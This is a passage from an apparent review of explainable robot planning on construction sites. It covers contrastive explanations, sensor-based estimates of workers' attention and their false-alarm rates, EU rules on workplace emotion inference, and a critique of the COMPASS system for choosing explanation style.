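In the second experiment, 27 people had the outdated map and judged whether the robot's plans were the best possible or only workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked were right in the great majority of cases, but Chakraborti and colleagues did not compare them with people who judged the same plans without an explanation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was the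 best one on their own map. People do not work out the best plan in their heads, as the formal definition assumes they do, so someone with no false beliefs may still have questions.

Krarup and colleagues showed 20 participants four planning problems and asked them to explain, in their own words, why a plan got worse or became impossible after a restriction was added. Of the 160 answers, 151 named at least one feature of the problem that software could remove, such as a time limit or a missing capability. This supports the general idea behind HELM, that people explain plans by picking out a few conditions. But only 71 of those answers named a single feature, so people tended to name more features than the algorithm. Of the 265 features named, 48 were irrelevant. For example, several people blamed the time it took to switch on a satellite's second camera, although the satellite could do that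 while doing something else. Software that copied human explanations too closely would repeat such mistakes.

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 experiment tested whether simpler explanations help. Twenty-eight students played a puzzle in which they had to turn on a switch and push a box to a target, without knowing the rules for each action. After every invalid move, half of them saw the full state and rules, and the other half saw a simplified version built around a condition that had failed. The simplified group finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group. Their overall workload score was 8.4, compared with 10.1, and most of the gap came from mental demand. The paper gives no significance tests for these differences, and each group had only 14 people, so the result is weak evidence that less detail helps. The software also chose the simplification at random from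 the failed conditions, rather than according to what each player knew, so the experiment doesn't show whether personalising the detail helps.

The order of the facts may matter as well. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the statements that would most raise the probability a listener assigns to the robot's real plan and goal. A statement that fits every likely plan, such as "r1 will leave room F", doesn't help the listener tell those plans apart. They showed 10 people 12 warehouse scenarios and revealed each plan, about nine steps long, one step at a time in natural order, in reverse, or with the most informative steps first. With the most informative steps first, people identified the robot's goal 85% of the time after seeing a fifth of the plan. To do as well, they needed half the plan in reverse order and nearly all of it in natural order.

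That would suit a supervisor who wants to know what r1 will achieve. For a worker standing in the doorway, the robot's first move matters most, and it comes first in the natural order. Persiani and Hellström tested only whether people could predict the goal.

There is also some evidence against contrastive explanations. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared two ways of describing how a trained system behaves in general: a complete description, and a list of its differences from a system the user already knew. The complete description generally worked better when it was no longer than the list. This result may not apply to a question about one detour, which is much narrower. But someone who will work beside r1 for months might be better off with a short account of all its habits than with a series of answers about single foils.

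### When the assumptions fail

HELM assumes that the listener's understanding is incomplete but not false. On a site it will often be both. The electrician may know that r1 needs a minimum charge for plumbing but think that 30% is enough. Sreedharan and colleagues handle this by including every fact in the planner's model in the lattice, even those the listener seems to know. Stating a fact in full then replaces whatever the person believed about it, though it also repeats some things they already knew. This works only for mistakes about things in the planner's model. If the electrician thinks that r1 is avoiding a loose cable, and the site description has no entry for cables, the software can't correct him.

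Ordinary model reconciliation needs still more information about the listener. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method assumes the user's model is known, and that a later one covers several possible models. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption of a known model unrealistic for robots that help people with daily tasks. In its method, a language model infers from the person's question what they have misunderstood. This avoids a long questionnaire, but the inference can be wrong.

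The assumption that the planner's own model is correct is more dangerous on a building site. Suppose the corridor reopened at noon and nobody updated the file. The supervisor, who has just walked through it, asks why r1 doesn't use it and is told that the corridor is closed. Under the formal definition, the supervisor holds a false belief and the software has corrected it. Nothing in the method changes M^R, the planner's model. Many site descriptions turned out to be incomplete in Vázquez and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that such errors would not be rare. The supervisor can dispute the reason, but the planner also needs a way to accept the supervisor's correction.

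Finally, people may not offer a foil. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots and collected 1,893 questions. The largest group (21%) concerned details of what the robot had done. Participants rated why-questions second lowest in importance among 12 categories, and gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficulties and make sure it acted correctly. Novices were more likely than experienced users to ask for simple facts. If building workers behave the same way, the people who know least about r1 will be the least likely to ask the kind of question that HELM needs.

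Some incomplete questions can still be answered. "Why not take the corridor?" leaves most of the route open, so the foil is every plan that uses the corridor. An extension of HELM can handle such questions, but only by blind search. "Why is r1 going to room B?" contains no foil. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest answering it by saying what the action makes possible later in the plan. For example, r1 is going there to charge so that it can start on the pipes.

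## Estimating a worker's attention and understanding

Software that only answers questions can't help a worker who doesn't ask any. Some researchers therefore try to estimate a person's cognitive state, meaning their current attention, understanding and mental effort, from their behaviour or from sensors on their body.

These levels can vary independently. Suppose r1 has stopped beside a half-fitted pipe in room D, and a worker is watching it from the doorway. She is paying attention to the robot, her mental effort is low, and she trusts r1, which has never hurt anyone. But she believes it has finished, when it is about to try again. A headset, a wristband and an eye tracker could all miss this misunderstanding. Most sensors give evidence about mental effort or attention. A few studies use them to predict trust, but a worker can trust a robot without knowing what it will do.

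### What each method can show

| Method | What it measures | What people infer | Problems on a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The worker's own answer | Effort, tiredness, trust | Noise and interruption; dust, sweat and helmets hardly matter |
| Repeating the plan back | The worker's account of what will happen | Understanding | Noise, language, and workers who repeat words without grasping them |
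| Task behaviour | Movements, pauses, mistakes | Current activity, attention | Loose motion sensors; dust on cameras |
| Time into the shift | Hours worked | Likely tiredness | None, but it ignores differences between people |
| Eye tracking | Gaze direction, pupil size, blinks | Visual attention, effort | Dust on lenses, glasses that slip with sweat, helmet brims that hide the eyes |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Heartbeats; how well the skin conducts electricity | Effort, stress, trust | Heat and lifting change both; movement shifts the sensor |
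| Brain signals (EEG) | Small voltages on the scalp | Effort, attention, tiredness | Sweat, head movement and helmets disturb the electrodes; dust can weaken their contact |

*Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* notes that questionnaires take time, interrupt work and can't follow fatigue from moment to moment. Sensor-based methods still depend on questionnaires, because researchers usually train a model to predict people's answers to one, such as the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The model therefore estimates the effort a person would have reported, including any bias in the answer.

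Having workers repeat the plan back is the only method in the table that tests understanding directly. Pilots similarly read back instructions from air traffic control. A good question is about a consequence of the plan, such as "What will r1 do if the first pipe doesn't fit?" A worker who answers that r1 will leave the room has not understood the part about retries, even if she can recite the task list. This method is suitable for a morning briefing, but not for when the robot is already moving towards her.

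Behaviour is easier to observe during work. *Revolutionizing the construction industry by cutting edge artificial intelligence approaches* describes a study that used phone motion sensors to recognise simulated tasks such as sawing and loading. Accuracy was 87–97% when the model was specific to the user and 62–96% when it was not. Knowing that someone is sawing helps software choose when to speak, but is little help in judging what that person knows. Keränen, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning-Based Fatigue Trend Analysis on IMU Wearable Sensor Data*, used motion sensors on construction site workers to follow trends in fatigue. A clock gives a cruder estimate of fatigue without sensors.

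*Gaze-based Attention Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) uses a camera in front of the operator to estimate the direction of their gaze and match it to areas of the workspace. Earlier tests of such systems guided people's gaze, but this paper's test used videos of people working with a robot on a task similar to industrial assembly.

A worker's gaze doesn't always show what she is attending to, since she may notice an excavator out of the corner of her eye without looking straight at it. In *I Can See Your Aim* (2018), people using a handheld robot that only followed their gaze did worse and reported a higher workload than when they did the job by hand. The paper suggests that the tracker was inaccurate and took no account of peripheral vision. A version that also used knowledge of the task did better than manual work.

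Gaze might also reveal confusion. *Towards Autonomous Collaborative Robots that Adapt and Explain* (2022), a workshop paper with preliminary results, proposes a robot that infers a person's mental state from gaze and bodily signals and uses it to decide when and what to explain. Even a reliable confusion detector would miss people who haven't noticed that anything is wrong, such as the worker in the doorway, who is sure that r1 has finished.

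Heart rate and skin conductance are easy to record at the wrist but hard to interpret. Wong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction*, reviewed 29 studies and found that researchers had used skin conductance to assess trust, mental effort and emotion. One source they cite links higher trust to lower skin conductance, but another found that the two rose together. *Monitoring Construction Workers’ Mental Workload Due to Heat Exposure*, a study of pipe workers, found that variation in the time between heartbeats was a good sign of the mental workload that heat causes, so a change in this signal doesn't show whether the cause is the weather or a confusing plan.

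EEG picks up brain activity more directly, but the voltages are only a few microvolts, and sweat can badly affect them by changing the skin's resistance (*Towards Effective Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces Dedicated to Gait Rehabilitation Systems*). *Dual-sided EEG electrode signals have varying correlations that depend on movement characteristics* reports that when a person walks, the noise from movement is larger than the brain signal, mainly because the electrodes shift against the scalp. Filters can remove some of this noise. In *Smart Helmet*, Von Rosenberg, Chanwimalueang and colleagues (2016) built electrodes into a standard helmet at the jaw, the forehead and behind the ears, and tested it on people walking and cycling, but they still had to deal with noise from movement.

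Even a clean signal needs interpretation. Baek, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of a Co-Worker’s Cognitive Response on Human-Robot Team Productivity*, calculated two scores from the strength of the brain's theta (θ), alpha (α) and beta (β) waves:

engagement = β / (α + θ)

vigilance = θ / β

Engagement here means involvement in the task, and vigilance means alertness to events outside it. More beta activity raises the engagement score and lowers the vigilance score. Someone absorbed in laying bricks could therefore score high on engagement but low on vigilance, and vigilance matters more for safety beside a robot.

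### How accurate the estimates are

Almost none of this work has taken place on building sites. Of the studies Wong and colleagues reviewed, 13 took place in laboratories and 15 in virtual environments. The participants were often students with no construction experience.

Liu, Habibnezhad and Jebelli (2021), in *Brainwave-driven human-robot collaboration in construction*, ran an early and influential study in which fourteen people wore EEG headsets while doing a construction task with a ground robot under different levels of mental load. The system estimated the load from their brainwaves, and the robot adjusted its working pace with 81.91% accuracy. Liu and Jebelli (2022), in *Worker-Aware Robotic Motion Planner in Construction for Improved Psychological Well-Being*, reached 86.4% accuracy in a simulated delivery task. When the load was undesirable, the robot kept a greater distance and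 moved at a more comfortable speed. Both systems changed how the robot moved, not how it explained a plan. It is unclear whether either accuracy figure was measured on people whose data was not used to train the model.

Brain signals differ a lot from person to person. If recordings from the same worker are in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well by learning that worker's peculiarities. A stricter test trains the model on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each participant. Only the stricter test shows how well the model would work on a new electrician.

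Al Imran, Karmakar and Nasirzadeh (2026), in *Simultaneous detection of physical and mental fatigue using limited-channel EEG*, show how large the difference may be. They list earlier studies of construction workers and machine operators that reported accuracies from about 89% to 99.6%. All of these studies split the data at random without keeping each person's recordings together. In their own study, 12 people wore a headband with four electrodes while they walked or jogged on a treadmill and then did a demanding task-switching exercise. The best accuracy for detecting fatigue in people left out of the training data was 72%. The studies used different tasks and models, so the way they split the data may not explain the whole gap. The 72% may also be slightly too high, because it is the best result from fifteen combinations of electrodes tested on the same 12 people.

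A larger dataset gave weaker results. For *MultiPhysio-HRC*, Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues (2025) recorded 55 people during mental tests and virtual-reality games. On another day, 42 of them took apart e-bike batteries, first by hand and then with a robot. The researchers also left one person out of the training data at a time. They sorted mental load into low, medium and high, and scored each model by F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The scores were between 0.37 and 0.41, while random guessing among three equally common levels would score about 0.33.

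These models were simple, and better ones may get more out of the data. But the researchers rescaled each person's signals using that person's own highest and lowest values. A system on a site would not have those values for a new worker, so it would need time to calibrate.

Trust prediction appears to do better. In *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people aged 18 to 32 took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks, using a keyboard to steer the arm on their own turns. They saw the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with an inverted picture. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, skin conductance and muscle activity, and they rated their trust in the robot after each block. A model combined these signals with a measure of the stack's stability, and predicted trust with 81.1% accuracy when trust was divided into three levels and 74.3% when it was divided into seven.

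The measure of stability, which a camera pointed at the blocks could provide, was enough to classify trust into three levels with 73.1% accuracy. Adding the body sensors raised accuracy by eight percentage points. Trust and reported mental effort were both highest in the hardest condition, so the model may partly have detected effort rather than trust. Guo and colleagues do not state whether they tested the model on people outside the training data. They cut the signals into short, overlapping windows and gave all the windows between two ratings the same trust score. If they split the windows at random, the training data would have contained near copies of the test data.

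Baek and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a model will transfer to new people. Eighteen students laid bricks with a robot arm while the researchers varied its speed, its distance, its autonomy and who led the work. Brain responses to these changes differed significantly between the two students in 149 of the 153 possible pairs. This count probably overstates the differences, because each comparison involved about sixteen statistical tests. With a 5% threshold and independent tests, more than half of the pairs would show at least one difference by chance, though the observed 97% is well above that.

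### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a detector that works equally well for everyone can mislead if the state it looks for is uncommon. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the moments when a worker's attention is low, and raises a false alarm in 20% of the others. Attention is low 10% of the time. In 100 such moments:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention low | 8 | 2 | 10 |
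| Attention normal | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The detector's overall accuracy is 80%, about the same as the figures for the brainwave-driven robot and the trust predictor. A device that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness here. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 9% for half the alarms to be right.

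The fatigue detector of Al Imran and colleagues shows the same problem with real data. The version they preferred, because it missed few cases, caught 30 of the 33 fatigued samples but also raised false alarms on 33 of the 75 others. Just under half of its alarms were correct, even though almost a third of the samples were fatigued. If only a tenth had been fatigued, about 19% of the alarms would have been correct with the same error rates.

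If software shortened the explanation of r1's work after every alarm, 18 of the 26 shortened explanations in the example would go to people who could have taken in the full one. If the software cut the warning that r1 may stop and start again, those people would lose information they needed. If shortening helps an inattentive person and harms an attentive one, the help must be more than 2.25 times as large as the harm (18 divided by 8) for the rule to do more good than harm.

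Every version should therefore keep the warning. An alarm is good enough for deciding whether to postpone the cost comparison, since a worker can ask for it later. A separate problem is how much an uncertain estimate should influence the rest of the wording.

A shorter message may help a worker who is overloaded, but a worker who is bored or looking elsewhere may first need a sound or a light to get their attention.

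Two alarms in a row would be right 64% of the time if their errors were independent, but the true figure is probably lower, because an electrode that has come loose under a helmet is likely to cause the same error twice. It would be better to check the first alarm against a different kind of evidence, such as the worker's answer when asked what r1 will do next, than to wait for a second alarm.

### Where sensors could help

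Monitoring is most justified where asking is impractical and a false alarm does little harm. A tired excavator operator may not notice how tired he is, and he can't fill in a questionnaire while he digs. If a robot wrongly classes a nearby worker as distracted and slows down, the site loses a few seconds, but a missed warning could do far more harm. Al Imran and colleagues chose their detector on the same reasoning, giving missed fatigue four times the weight of false alarms.

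Training is another promising use. Wong and colleagues describe a study that combined brain, heart and skin signals to estimate people's mental load while they learned to lay bricks with a lifting robot. An instructor could use such an estimate to decide when to slow the lesson down, then check the estimate by asking the trainee a question.

Baek and colleagues also estimated what would happen if each person worked with robot settings chosen from their own brain responses. All 18 would have had moderate engagement and vigilance, and each team of one person and one robot would have laid an average of 298 bricks an hour. Of the three approaches they compared, only choosing settings purely for speed gave a higher output. These estimates come from a model rather than a trial with those settings, but they suggest that adapting to individuals need not reduce productivity much.

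### What employers may monitor

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. According to the European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on inferring emotions covers inferences from biometric data, including eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG. Under the guidelines, workplaces include open-air and temporary sites, and the ban protects contractors as well as employees.

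The Commission treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain, so the ban does not cover a system that detects a tired driver and suggests a break. The boundary isn't always clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that tiredness and pain also show in people's expressions, which can look like signs of emotion.

Attention is harder to classify. The guidelines allow software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but not emotion recognition that infers their interest and attention. By the same reasoning, a site could probably record whether a worker looked at r1, but not infer that it bored him. The guidelines' examples don't settle whether estimating mental effort would count as inferring an emotion. Predicting trust looks riskier, because Guo and colleagues define trust as an attitude, and the Commission warns that calling an emotion an attitude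 does not avoid the ban.

The safety exception lets an employer measure stress or poor concentration only if it would create a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines. The monitoring must be necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration and scale, and the employer may not use the data to judge performance. Monitoring a worker beside an excavator might therefore be allowed, but monitoring a cost manager so that her report can be shortened when she seems stressed would not. The employer must also consider less intrusive methods, such as having workers repeat the plan back.

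Under the guidelines, employers must consult workers or their representatives about such technology and will also need consent under data protection law. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, and a worker who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse, so her signed consent may not be enough. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinates.

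In the United States, legal protection for this kind of data varies by state. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written notice and a signed release before a company collects fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the iris, retina, hand or face. The act does not list brainwaves or heart rate. It also allows an employer to make signing the release a condition of employment. California added neural data to its privacy law in 2024. That law covers employees of larger companies, but it mainly lets them limit how the company uses sensitive data and does not require their consent beforehand. Colorado also protected neural data in 2024, but the privacy act it amended excludes people acting as employees.

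Workers may object to monitoring even where it is legal. Al Imran and colleagues wanted to use fewer electrodes because headsets with many of them are uncomfortable to wear for long and interrupt work. In its guidelines, the Commission warns that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work, so a stress detector could add to the stress it measures. Most of the sensor research can't show how workers would react, because so many of the participants were students. Baek and colleagues chose students partly because fear of losing their jobs might bias construction workers against robots. That choice may have made the brain responses easier to interpret.

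## Choosing detail, tone and format under uncertainty

Software that estimates a worker's attention will often be wrong, so a designer has to decide how much the estimate should change the explanation. COMPASS, which Vázquez and colleagues presented in April 2026, calculates this. It combines the reader's role, an uncertain estimate of their cognitive state, and a count of how often people in the same role have accepted each style of explanation to set the length, tone and layout of the text about the plan.

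### From a site description to a text

In COMPASS, a language model converts a plain English description of the site into the planner's file format, guided by written instructions and one finished example. The example is necessary because planners accept very different formats. An engineer can inspect the file before the planner uses it.

The planner comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on a vineyard where workers and robots share the jobs. Calculating exact chances of success becomes impractical as problems grow, so the software first finds a plan that completes every task, assuming no task fails, and then adds retries and chances of success. It then searches for revised versions of that plan and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones that reach the 95% minimum.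 If a task fails later, the software switches to another stored plan if it can and plans from scratch only as a last resort, and the new plan can trigger a new explanation.

When someone asks for an explanation, COMPASS completes a prompt, the written instruction that a language model receives. The template has a blank for the reader's profile and three more, called slots, for the style:

| Slot | Options |
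|---|---|
| Level of detail | Long and detailed; concise summary |
| Tone | Technical and formal; casual and simple |
| Format | Step-by-step list; single paragraph; bullet points |

That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 styles for each of the three profiles. The profile also changes the content slightly: the prompt includes instructions to focus on cost and high-level risk for finance and administrative staff, and to use analogies and simple terms for non-experts.

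The rest of the template is the same for everyone. It specifies a summary of the actions, an explanation of the Pareto front (the set of trade-offs that the Pareto-optimal plans offer), and the details of the best plan on it. It gives no rule for picking the best plan, although none of these plans beats another on both cost and chance of success. The first author, Vazquez (2026), writes in *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?* that a worker "just needs clear, step-by-step instructions on what to do next", but this template would also give the worker an explanation of Pareto optimality in a casual tone. COMPASS adapts the style of an explanation much more than its content. Unlike model reconciliation, it doesn't look for a foil or a false belief.

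### How COMPASS makes its choice

COMPASS fills the slots by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. The model consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, observations that give partial information about the state, and rewards. Since the software can't observe the true state, it uses a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

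The hidden part in COMPASS is the person's true level of each cognitive skill, such as attention or understanding, on a scale like low, medium and high. The observation is the level a predictor outputs. For each profile, the designer supplies the probability of every combination of true and predicted level. If the hypothetical attention detector with 80% accuracy is used on a site where attention is low 10% of the time, the four probabilities are 0.08 (low attention, alarm), 0.02 (low, no alarm), 0.18 (normal, alarm) and 0.72 (normal, no alarm). An alarm then raises the belief that attention is low from 10% to about 31%.

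With two skills and three slots, the model reads two predictions, makes three choices and stops. Each choice earns a reward that depends on past feedback and on how well the option suits the person's true state. COMPASS estimates the acceptance rate r of an option within a profile as

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

The added numbers work like one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection, so an option that nobody has tried starts at 50%. The reward, or utility, is

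utility = 5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88

Here κ is 1 if the option suits the reader's state, 0.75 if it partly suits it, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Utility therefore ranges from 5 to 20. The minimum of 5 reflects an assumption that a poor explanation is better than none, which is doubtful for someone standing next to a moving robot. Vázquez and colleagues point out that other minimum and maximum values would lead to the same choices.

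The exponent comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. It makes improvements to unpopular options slightly more valuable than equal improvements to popular ones. With κ at 1, raising acceptance from 20% to 30% adds 1.56 units, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 1.35. The formula contains no losses, although prospect theory is best known for the idea that losses weigh more than equal gains. So a text that led a worker to walk in front of r1 would still score at least 5 units, and more if workers tended to accept texts in that style.

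A program called PRISM then finds the choices with the highest expected total utility, averaged over the belief state.

### Why the expert's paragraph became a list

Vázquez and colleagues illustrate the method with a sequence of four requests for an explanation of the construction plan.

| Request | Reader | What changed | Detail | Tone | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Non-expert | First request | Concise | Casual | Step-by-step list |
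| t1 | AI expert | New profile | Detailed | Technical | Paragraph |
| t2 | Same AI expert | Feedback from other AI experts | Detailed | Technical | Step-by-step list |
| t3 | Same AI expert | Lower predicted attention after a long day | Concise | Technical | Bullet points |

Between t1 and t2, the record for paragraphs goes from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 and 57. If paragraphs suit the expert's state, so that κ is 1, the scores are:

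t1: r = 30/39 ≈ 0.769, utility ≈ 16.9

t2: r = 35/93 ≈ 0.376, utility ≈ 11.3

An untried format has r = 0.5 and scores about 13.2. The paper doesn't give the record for step-by-step lists, but a list that no expert had seen would lose to the paragraph at t1 and beat it at t2. With 34 acceptances, the paragraph would fall behind an untried format at its 35th rejection, so the result wasn't close.

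The expert at t2 gets a list because other experts rejected paragraphs, even if she liked hers. COMPASS also treats every rejection alike, whatever the reason. If a supervisor rejects a text because it says that a corridor he has just walked through is closed, the rejection counts against the style, and the next version may give the same false reason in bullet points.

### When an uncertain estimate should shorten the text

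The effect of an attention estimate is easiest to see with two options. Suppose people in some role accept long texts 80% of the time and short ones 60% of the time. Long texts suit normal attention, short ones suit low attention, and κ is 0.5 for a mismatch. If q is the probability that attention is low, the expected utilities are

long: 5 + 15 × 0.8^0.88 × (1 − 0.5q) ≈ 5 + 12.33 × (1 − 0.5q)

short: 5 + 15 × 0.6^0.88 × (0.5 + 0.5q) ≈ 5 + 9.57 × (0.5 + 0.5q)

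The two are equal at q ≈ 0.69, so COMPASS would choose the short text only if its estimated chance of low attention were above 69%.

The detector described above never raises q enough to change the choice of text. An alarm raises q to 31% and silence lowers it to about 3%, so the reader would get the long text either way. An alarm could change the choice only if attention were low more than about 36% of the time. Even if it were low half the time, using the detector would raise the average utility only from 14.2 to 14.9.

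The source of the probabilities therefore matters. Vázquez and colleagues suggest taking them from the predictor's confusion matrix, a table of its right and wrong predictions in a test. If attention was low in half of the test samples, 80% of alarms would be right according to the matrix, and COMPASS would shorten the text after every alarm. But on a site where attention is low only 10% of the time, 69% of those alarms would be false.

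The switching point also depends heavily on κ. If a mismatch had a κ of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the short text would be the better choice only above 94%. By comparison, raising the prospect theory exponent from 0.88 to 1 only moves the switching point from 69% to 71%. Yet the designers set the values of κ by their own judgement, and feedback never changes them.

COMPASS also doesn't keep separate acceptance counts for different cognitive states. If tired experts reject long texts, it can't attribute the rejections to tiredness, so it lowers the score of long texts for all experts, including alert ones. The bullet points at t3 are therefore based on the designers' assumptions about tired readers, and nobody has shown that tired experts prefer them.

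### Choices that reveal nothing about the reader

A POMDP is most useful when an action can reveal part of the hidden state, as trying a door handle reveals whether the door is locked. In the code that Vázquez and colleagues published, choosing an option only advances a step counter. It doesn't change the person's hidden skill levels or produce a new observation. The paper describes its POMDPs as encoding how actions influence future hidden states, but the published code doesn't include any such influence.

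This makes the problem much simpler than its name suggests. The reward for each slot is also independent of the other slots, so the best policy is to choose the option in each slot with the highest average utility, weighted by the belief state. There are only seven options to compare, few enough for a spreadsheet. However, because the rewards are independent, the model can't represent that a long text may be readable as a list but tiring as a paragraph.

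COMPASS learns from feedback between requests, but it never tries an option just to learn about it. Suppose the first two experts to see a step-by-step list reject it. The list's estimated acceptance falls to 25% and its utility to 9.4. COMPASS would then not use it as long as any other format scored higher, even if nine in ten experts would have liked it. Contextual bandits, a simpler family of methods, deal with this by occasionally trying options with little data. Vázquez and colleagues argue against bandits, saying that these methods assume the software can observe everything relevant about the user. But a bandit could treat the predicted attention level as another observation.

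*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) presents a POMDP that does gather information. Its hidden state is the user's type, and each type is defined by the false beliefs its users hold about the task. After each step of the robot's plan, the user marks the robot's actions as expected or unexpected, and the software updates the probability of each type. The software can also withhold an explanation to see whether the user is puzzled. On the construction site, a worker who marks r1's restart as unexpected probably doesn't know about retries. Withholding the warning about restarts to test this would be reckless beside a real robot, but harmless in a briefing the day before.

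Deliberately gathering information about the user brought little benefit in their simulations. A method that ignores the value of information did about as well as one that looked two steps ahead, because a wrong guess about the user soon became clear from the next answers. In a rescue scenario with five user types, the penalty for not knowing the type in advance was between 0.9 and 2 for both methods. Treating everyone as the same type brought a penalty of about 12. COMPASS may therefore lose less from not looking ahead than from getting no answers while it explains.

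Soni and colleagues also tested their explanations on 40 people. Half received personalised explanations, and the other half received explanations meant to satisfy all five types at once. The personalised group scored 3.45 out of 4 on a quiz and finished in 101 seconds, while the other group scored 2.6 and took 120 seconds. The researchers had assigned each participant one of the five sets of false beliefs, so every participant matched a type on the software's list, but a real electrician might not.

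### What the COMPASS studies found

The evaluation first tested the translation into the planner's format. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced workable files for only 4 of the 20 construction variants, but both matched DeepSeek-V3.2's perfect score on the vineyard. The paper reports that an inspection found the relevant information intact in the files, but it also lists verifying this as future work. A workable plan doesn't show that the files are accurate, because if a language model gave r2 a skill it lacks, the planner would still use it.

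The 32 participants in the main user study were 15 AI experts, 4 domain experts from finance and management, and 13 non-experts. They read explanations written by Gemini, and each group started with the style that COMPASS had chosen for its profile. Participants rated the level of detail, tone and format from 1 to 5, selected the style they preferred, read a new version in that style, and rated it again. The table shows the number of changes in these ratings, with three ratings per person for each scenario.

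| Group | People | Construction: rose / same / fell | Vineyard: rose / same / fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 13 | 16 / 10 / 13 | 17 / 15 / 7 |
| AI experts | 15 | 21 / 14 / 10 | 24 / 10 / 11 |
| Domain experts | 4 | 3 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

The paper's text attributes the seven falls and three rises in ratings to the non-experts, but its table shows that they came from the domain experts. That group had only four people, so the changes may not mean much. All four had given the tone of the first construction text the top mark, so that rating could only fall or stay the same.

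The clearest gains were in the AI experts' ratings of the format. After they chose the format themselves, their average rating rose from 3.3 to 4.5 for the construction text and from 2.7 to 4.0 for the vineyard text. This suggests that paragraph form was a poor starting format for them.

The study can't show that COMPASS adapts well to a person's state, because it never estimated anyone's state. Vázquez and colleagues assume that a suitable predictor exists. The POMDP set only the starting style, and the second text followed the preferences that participants had just stated, so the study tested letting people choose their own style. The results were mixed. In the construction scenario, 30 of the 96 ratings fell after people got the style they had asked for.

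Participants also rated whether the new text had helped them understand the plan better, and most gave it 3 to 5 out of 5. Nearly all the domain experts gave it 4 or 5, although they had liked its style less. The study did not test anyone's understanding. Everyone had also already read one explanation of the same plan, and no comparison group read a second version in a random style, so the improvement participants reported may have come from reading about the plan twice.

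Readers often failed to recognise the style they were given. Of the 19 people who got a detailed text about the construction plan, 12 called it a summary, though 13 of 19 recognised the detailed text about the vineyard. Only 14 of 32 identified the format of the construction text correctly. Some of the lists mixed numbers with bullet points, which probably added to the confusion. More readers, 26 of 32, identified the tone correctly. Calculating whether to use a list or bullet points doesn't help readers who can't tell them apart.

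In a separate study, five computer scientists read all 72 explanations and guessed the intended audience of each. They were right 49.8% of the time for the construction site and 62.4% for the vineyard, compared with 33.3% for random guesses among three profiles. They also answered "unsure" about 11% of the time for the construction texts. The success rates for the three construction profiles average only 45%, so the 49.8% probably leaves out the unsure answers. Texts for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 37% for the construction site and 23% for the vineyard. Vázquez and colleagues attribute this to the technical terms in the plans, and the template's compulsory passage on the Pareto front must have contributed. These results don't show whether a plumber would understand a text written for plumbers.

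### Acceptance and understanding

COMPASS learns only whether people accept an explanation, and other research suggests that acceptance is a poor guide to whether the explanation helped them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), people directed a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, the software suggested a turn and gave its reason as a sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and an attentive person could identify them from the reasons given.

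The 30 participants in the first experiment liked the sentences best, but those who preferred a particular form did not perform better with it. A second experiment with 60 people compared rules for choosing the form. One rule followed what each person liked. Another, the balanced rule, did the same when it predicted a correct turn, but favoured the forms that had helped that person avoid mistakes when a mistake seemed likely. People gave the liking rule more positive feedback during the task, but they also followed more wrong advice under it than under the balanced rule. COMPASS's reward is close to the liking rule.

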